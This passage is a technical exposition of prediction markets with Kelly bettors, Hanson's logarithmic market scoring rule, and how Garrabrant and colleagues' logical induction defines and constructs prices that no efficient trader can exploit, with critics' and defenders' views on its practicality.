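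A half-Kelly bettor can also be seen as dividing their money equally between an account that bets on their own belief and one that never bets. Garrabrant's half-Kelly bettor rebalances the two accounts after every round, and so keeps deferring to the market even after beating it. Beygelzimer and colleagues propose not rebalancing, so that λ rises when the bettor's own forecasts do well and falls when they do badly. Someone who starts with half in each account can then never lose more than half their money.

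### Paying the score in dollars

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, uses the log score to pay traders in a market where anyone can replace the current probability with a new one. Once the result is known, each trader receives the log score of their probability minus the log score of the one they replaced, multiplied by a fixed sum of money. If that sum is $100, a trader who moves the probability from 50% to 80% gains $68 if the event happens and loses $132 if it does not. In contrast, a Kelly bettor with $100 who believes 80% and faces a price of 0.5 would gain or lose $60.

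A trader in Hanson's market gains or loses the difference in scores in dollars, while for a Kelly bettor that difference is the change in the logarithm of wealth. Gains under Hanson's rule therefore add up instead of compounding, and the price is not an average weighted by wealth. A trader who cares only about expected money and can afford the possible loss will move the price to their own belief, however much they have won or lost before.

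A sponsor pays Hanson's traders, so they don't need anyone to take the other side of their bets. Each trader is paid the new score minus the old one, so the intermediate scores cancel when the payments are added up. The sponsor's total payment therefore depends only on the first and last probabilities, and in the example it is at most $100, however many people trade.

### Bettors who learn from prices or move them

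The sponsor's money also gives well-informed people a reason to take part. In an ordinary betting market, a rational person should wonder why anyone is willing to bet against them. As Beygelzimer and colleagues acknowledge, if all traders are rational and know that they all are, the price contains at least as much information as any one of them. Each should then set λ to 0, and nobody would bet. Their model avoids this by assuming that full-Kelly bettors ignore what the price reveals about other people's information.

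Real traders learn from prices, which makes it hard to tell why prediction markets are accurate. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) thought that this learning might matter at least as much as the movement of money to better forecasters. But in Bottazzi and Giachini's market, prices became less accurate when traders adapted their beliefs to past prices.

The model also assumes that bettors ignore their own effect on the price, which is reasonable only when there are many bettors. Grady and colleagues note that Bill Benter, who used Kelly staking on a large scale, limited his bets because they affected prices.

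Another simplification is that every bet pays out before the next one begins. If bettors still hold earlier contracts, as the models did in Beuoy's tests, the price remains the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, as long as each bettor's wealth includes those contracts, valued at the new price.

### Other attitudes to risk

If the bettors do not have logarithmic utility, the price is generally a different kind of average. Storkey, Millin and Geras (2012) worked out several cases in *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets*. With exponential utility, a common form, the price comes from multiplying the beliefs together and taking a root, and wealth has no effect on it. For the bettors who believe 0.8 and 0.4, the price would be 0.62 instead of 0.60.

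When bettors have power utilities, as Samuelson's Tom and Harriet do, wealth still moves by Bayes' rule, but with an adjusted belief in place of each bettor's real one. At a price of 0.6, Harriet would bet on an 80% belief as though it were 71%. Her caution has much the same effect on her bets as fractional Kelly.

Storkey and colleagues built markets whose traders were machine-learning programs that classify data. Markets of traders with varied power utilities generally predicted better than those with logarithmic utility, so exact Bayesian updating was not the most accurate way to combine these programs. They point out that Bayesian updating suits cases where one trader is right and the others are wrong, but the best available forecast is often a mixture.

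### Which traders survive

Blume and Easley studied traders who also decide how much of their wealth to consume. Each trader has a discount factor β, and a trader with logarithmic utility reinvests a share β of their wealth each period. In the long run, only traders with the highest value of log β − D(π||p) can survive. This condition doesn't depend on the shape of the utility function if total resources are bounded and there is a contract for every outcome.

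If everyone is equally patient, the trader whose beliefs are closest to the truth in relative entropy ends up with everything, and the price converges to those beliefs, even if they are wrong. If patience differs, a less accurate trader can win. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and one trader knows this but reinvests 95% of their wealth each period. A trader who thinks the chance is 64% and reinvests 99% will eventually own nearly everything, because the extra saving raises their relative growth rate by 0.060 bits per period and the error lowers it by 0.059.

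A trader with inaccurate beliefs can also win when some contracts are missing. In an example Blume and Easley mention, a trader's excessive optimism leads them to save too much, and they come to dominate the market.

*Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies traders who change their beliefs as they see more results. Some are Bayesians, who update the weights they give to a list of possible probabilities. Others are no-regret learners, whose algorithms guarantee that their average growth rate will approach that of the best fixed forecast chosen with hindsight. A trader's regret is the total amount by which their growth falls short of that forecast's. The difference between two traders' regrets determines the ratio of their wealth, so a trader survives only if their regret stays no more than a constant above every rival's.

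This is a much harder test than having low average regret. A Bayesian whose finite list includes the true probability has bounded expected regret, so a no-regret learner whose total regret keeps growing, even as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds, will lose almost everything to that Bayesian. But if the true probability isn't on the list, the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to time, and any no-regret learner eventually takes nearly all the money. Tiny random errors in weighing new evidence against old also ruin the Bayesian in the long run, even if they average out to zero.

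A Bayesian bettor can take a long time to lose to a no-regret learner. In one simulation, the true probability was 0.7. The Bayesian considered only 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, and the learner considered 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. The learner held almost all the money in the second half of a million rounds, but during the first 10,000 rounds the Bayesian held at least half the money about half the time. The comparison favoured the learner because only its list included the true probability, and the Bayesian won when both lists included it.

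### When averaging is the wrong way to combine beliefs

Even with rational updating, a wealth-weighted average can waste information. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares ways of combining two forecasts of the same event. Averaging is correct if the forecasts describe alternative situations, only one of which is real. If they come from independent evidence, and both forecasters started from 50%, the right method is to multiply the odds. Two forecasts of 80%, each equivalent to odds of 4 to 1, then combine to 16 to 1, or 94%.

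The price in a market of Kelly bettors is the average of their forecasts, weighted by wealth, so two bettors who both say 80% produce a price of 0.80 however the money is divided between them. To measure how much growth averaging loses when forecasts are independent, Tammet and colleagues simulated 100,000 even-money bets based on pairs of such forecasts. Multiplying the odds earned 0.415 bits of growth per round, and averaging earned 0.326. After 100 rounds, the difference of 0.089 bits per round leaves someone who averages with about 1/478 of the wealth of someone who multiplies. When the forecasts described alternative situations, averaging did better by 0.085 bits.

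The market could still correct the error if someone who saw both forecasts joined and bet on the combined odds. A newcomer with little money would at first gain about 0.089 bits per round against the averaged price. As their share of the wealth grew, the price in rounds where the other two both said 80% would move towards 0.94. If the newcomer began with a thousandth of the money, the market's total log loss would never exceed the newcomer's by more than about 10 bits.

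## Logical induction: beliefs as prices that no efficient trader can exploit

A Kelly bettor divides their money among outcomes of which exactly one will occur. These outcomes are easy to list for a horse race, but for a set of unproved mathematical statements, we may not know which combinations of true and false are possible. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this kind of ignorance. It requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Like every truth of arithmetic, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so anyone who obeys the rule must be as sure of it as they are that 1 + 1 = 2, even if they have never calculated the digit. I. J. Good, who proposed the log score, recognised this problem in 1950.

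The usual argument for the rules of probability is that people who break them are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to them but together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also take money from someone who hasn't, so only a person who knew every mathematical fact would be safe. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a weaker requirement that allows some losses, as long as no trading strategy that a computer can produce in reasonable time earns unlimited profits from someone's probabilities at limited risk. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe this as a weakened ban on Dutch books.

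### Markets, traders and exploitation

In this theory, a market is a computable sequence of price lists. The list for day n gives every sentence in a formal language a price between 0 and 1, and a contract on a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A program called the deductive process runs alongside the market and publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n it might publish every theorem that can be proved from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, in at most n characters.

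A trader is a program that produces a strategy each day. The strategy is a formula that turns the prices so far, including that day's, into orders to buy and sell. For example, a trader might buy four contracts on 1 + 1 = 2 at 90 cents, sell three on 1 + 1 ≠ 2 at 5 cents, and sell one on Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net cost of $2.47. The trader is efficient if the time it needs to write its strategy for day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n.

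Many sentences have neither a proof nor a disproof, so their contracts never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every world that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in a way that respects the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". The process rules out a world by publishing a theorem that is false in it. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all remaining worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

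Suppose a market prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents for ever, and a trader buys one contract every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's position develops like this:

| Day | Contracts held | Total spent | Lowest net worth | Highest net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | 10 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $500 | $500 | $500 |

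The trader's net worth never falls below −$4.50 and grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

A trader can exploit a market even if nobody ever proves the sentences it buys. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B. Ten contracts on A at 20 cents and ten on B at 30 cents cost $5. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, they are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, and the trader can repeat the purchase as long as the prices stay the same.

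The definition also counts gains that exist in only some of the remaining worlds. If a sentence's price fell towards 0 even though the axioms could not refute it, a trader could buy one contract on it for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, and so on, spending less than $1 altogether. The sentence would always be true in some remaining world, and the trader's net worth there would grow without limit. A logical inductor's price for a sentence therefore tends to 0 only if the axioms refute the sentence and, similarly, to 1 only if they prove it.

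### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing an algorithm with three parts.

The first part, MarketMaker, takes one trader's strategy for day n and finds prices at which that trader gains at most 2^−n dollars in any world. Given any list of prices, we can raise the price of each sentence by the number of contracts the trader would buy at those prices, or lower it by the number it would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only contracts that cost $1 and sells only contracts that cost nothing, so it cannot make a profit. MarketMaker searches through lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to keep the trader's gain within the 2^−n limit. The trader's total gain over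 all days is then less than $1.

Brouwer's theorem applies only if the orders vary continuously with the prices. Suppose a trader buys one contract if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. The adjustment moves every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to 0, so it leaves no price unchanged. If the orders changed gradually from buying to selling as the price rose, the trader would neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

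Continuity also allows the market to price sentences about itself, such as "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". A contract on this sentence pays $1 if the day-n price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. As n grows, a logical inductor's price on day n gets so close to 50 cents that efficient traders cannot profit from guessing which side of 50 cents it will be on.

The second part, Budgeter, takes a trader and a budget of b dollars. It scales down the trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than b in any remaining world, and changes nothing if the trader would never have lost that much.

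TradingFirm, the third part, merges all efficient traders into one. It pairs every program with every polynomial time limit and stops any program that exceeds its limit. Trader number k joins on day k. The firm runs a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b and multiplies that copy's orders by 2^−(k+b). With these weights, the copies can lose at most $2 in total.

Each day, MarketMaker sets prices against TradingFirm. If an efficient trader could exploit those prices, so could one of its budgeted copies. The other copies can lose at most $2 in total, so the firm's gains would also be unlimited. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's gains below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

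### Why prices run ahead of proofs

A program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though the axioms cannot prove that it does so for every input. For each input n, the statement "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" still has a proof, because running the program on n would verify it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's price for the nth statement on day n tends to 1, even if the run would take far longer than n days. The same is true of any series of theorems that an efficient program can write down, however hard they are to prove.

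To see why, suppose the price of the nth statement on day n were below 95 cents for infinitely many values of n. A trader could buy one of these contracts, wait for the proof, make at least 5 cents and then look for another. It would never have more than one contract awaiting proof, so it could not lose more than $1, but it would make a profit infinitely often. No efficient trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the price can be below 95 cents only finitely many times. The same argument works for any other price below $1.

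The full proof has to make the trader continuous and efficient. The trader starts buying when the price falls to 97.5 cents and gradually increases its purchase to a whole contract at 95 cents. Each day it runs only as much of the deductive process as it has time for, so it may discover a proof some time after publication.

Similar arguments establish many other properties. Every price converges, because if one kept swinging between two levels, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. In the limit, prices obey the rules of probability. If no efficient strategy can find a pattern in the later digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n tends to 10 cents.

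### From log-score leads to exploitation

Garrabrant and colleagues present their work as extending that of Beygelzimer and colleagues from ordinary events to every sentence in a formal language. In a Kelly market, however, each bettor has a probability for every outcome, and the price is the wealth-weighted average of those probabilities. Traders in logical induction don't need probabilities. A trader might compare the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, without any view on whether the sentence is true.

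The standard of success is also different. The trader who buys 1 + 1 = 2 every day makes 50 cents a day once the proof has appeared. It still exploits the market, even though its growth rate tends to zero as 50 cents becomes a smaller fraction of its wealth.

The growth identity still connects the two theories. The following argument is a sketch from the definitions, not a full proof. Suppose an efficient program forecasts a series of sentences, and a Kelly trader with $1 bets on those forecasts. With wealth W, a forecast of p and a price of q, the trader should buy

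W(p − q)/(q(1 − q))

contracts, or sell them if the number is negative. Once the bets have settled, its wealth is 2 raised to the power of the forecaster's total log-score lead over the market. The trader can never lose more than its original $1. If the lead grows without limit, so does the trader's wealth, which means that the trader exploits the market. Against a logical inductor, the forecaster's lead must therefore stay below some fixed number of bits, however long the series.

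The sketch needs three conditions. Each bet must settle before the next one begins, so that the trader has the same wealth in every remaining world. The trader must be able to check each result efficiently, because its next order depends on its wealth. Prices must stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, because the formula for the order divides by q and 1 − q. Garrabrant and colleagues use a condition much like the first two to prove that prices have no lasting bias on a series of sentences. They assume that an efficient program can work out how earlier sentences turned out before the next one is priced.

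These conditions rule out many interesting cases. If proofs take longer and longer to arrive, the trader must skip most sentences while it waits, and only its lead on the sentences it bets on counts.

In the algorithm described above, the weights limit how large the lead can be. TradingFirm gains less than $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, so the copy of trader k with budget b gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. A Kelly trader that starts with $1, and places its first bet after joining the firm, can therefore lead by at most about k + 2.6 bits. This resembles the limit of log(1/w) for a bettor who starts with a share w of the money in a Kelly market. Suppose trader number 20 forecasts 70% for a series of sentences, 70% of which are true. If the algorithm priced them all at 0.50, the trader would reach its limit after about 190 bets, so the algorithm cannot keep mispricing them this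 way for much longer.

### Partial answers

A deductive process may reveal only part of an answer, as when it proves "A or B". Kelly bettors in an ordinary market can handle partial answers without special preparation. Suppose a bettor gives a home win, a draw and an away win probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the prices are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. For each dollar of wealth, the bettor owns 1.25 contracts on a home win, one on a draw and two-thirds of one on an away win. If everyone then learns only that the home side did not win, the two remaining prices rise to 0.50 each, and the bettor's contracts are worth 83 cents. A Kelly bet on whether the home side would win would also have left 83 cents.

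If bettors learn only that the outcome belongs to some group, a Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by the bettor's probability for the group divided by the group's price. Bettors do not need to know beforehand which question will get an answer. The same rule holds for a continuous range of outcomes, such as the points where a dart might land. But it assumes that the market immediately works out the right new prices for the remaining outcomes. In mathematics this could require unlimited computation, so logical induction instead values contracts in every remaining world.

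### Can every logical inductor be a market?

In the paper's algorithm, TradingFirm trades against the prices and nobody takes the other side. John Wentworth argues in *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* that any logical inductor's prices, however a program computes them, are also the prices of some market that includes all the efficient traders.

The argument starts with one trader and adds a second that always places the opposite orders, so buying and selling balance at whatever prices one wants to reproduce. With unlimited money, the second trader could do this at any prices, even unreasonable ones. If its budget is finite, it can continue forever only if the first trader's gains are bounded, which they are if the first trader cannot exploit the prices.

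Wentworth extends the construction to all efficient traders at once, provided that their total budget is finite. The later traders also need small enough weights, because infinitely many limited gains can add up to an unlimited total. A suitable market therefore always exists, but a logical inductor does not have to simulate one.

### How long the guarantees take

The theorems show that prices eventually become accurate, but they put no limit on how long this takes. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can calculate, for every theorem and every target below $1, how long the price will take to rise above the target and stay there. Such a program could be used to decide whether any sentence is a theorem, by checking whether its price had risen above the target by the calculated time, and no program can decide that for every sentence.

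Critics in online discussions of the paper have argued that the criterion is therefore too weak to be useful. It distinguishes limited profits from unlimited ones, but does not account for how quickly the market corrects a mistake. Only finitely many traders have joined TradingFirm by any given day. If the algorithm stopped admitting traders after an astronomically large number, nobody alive today would ever see a different price, yet the proofs would no longer apply. The critics conclude that the criterion cannot explain why such an algorithm would work well in practice.

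Defenders reply that no market could meet a single deadline for all traders, because a trader's program can contain any number of facts that are hard to compute, and the trader can profit from them until the market catches up. Defenders also point out that one efficient trader can look for many patterns at once, so resisting even a few traders is an achievement. The algorithm also limits each trader's total profit, though this limit does not show when the trader will make it.

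That limit is useful only for traders near the start of the list, and the paper allows the list any order. There are about 2^100 programs of 100 bits, so such a program could easily be trader number 2^100, and its log-score lead could then reach about 2^100 bits. Defenders have suggested weighting traders by the length of their programs. If a 100-bit program had a weight of about 2^−100, its lead could reach only about 100 bits. Critics reply that any practical success would come from the choice of weights and not from the criterion.

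Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is extremely slow, and nobody can direct it to a particular question. More examples alone cannot make it certain of a general law. For the program that outputs 0, 1 or 2, the price of each individual statement tends to 1, but the price of the general statement does not, because the axioms do not prove it. The theory also does not guarantee sensible answers about what would follow if a known theorem were false.

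*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also notes that the theory gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can achieve and no usable estimate of how much computation a particular task will need.

Logical inductors assign probabilities but do not make decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, developed a related theory for agents that do. In place of traders, it uses hypotheses about the rewards an agent can get. A rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose promised rewards it receives. The theory also covers games, where assuming that players know every logical fact can lead to contradictions because the players try to predict one another. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a folk theorem describing the strategies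 that such agents can settle on when they play against each other.
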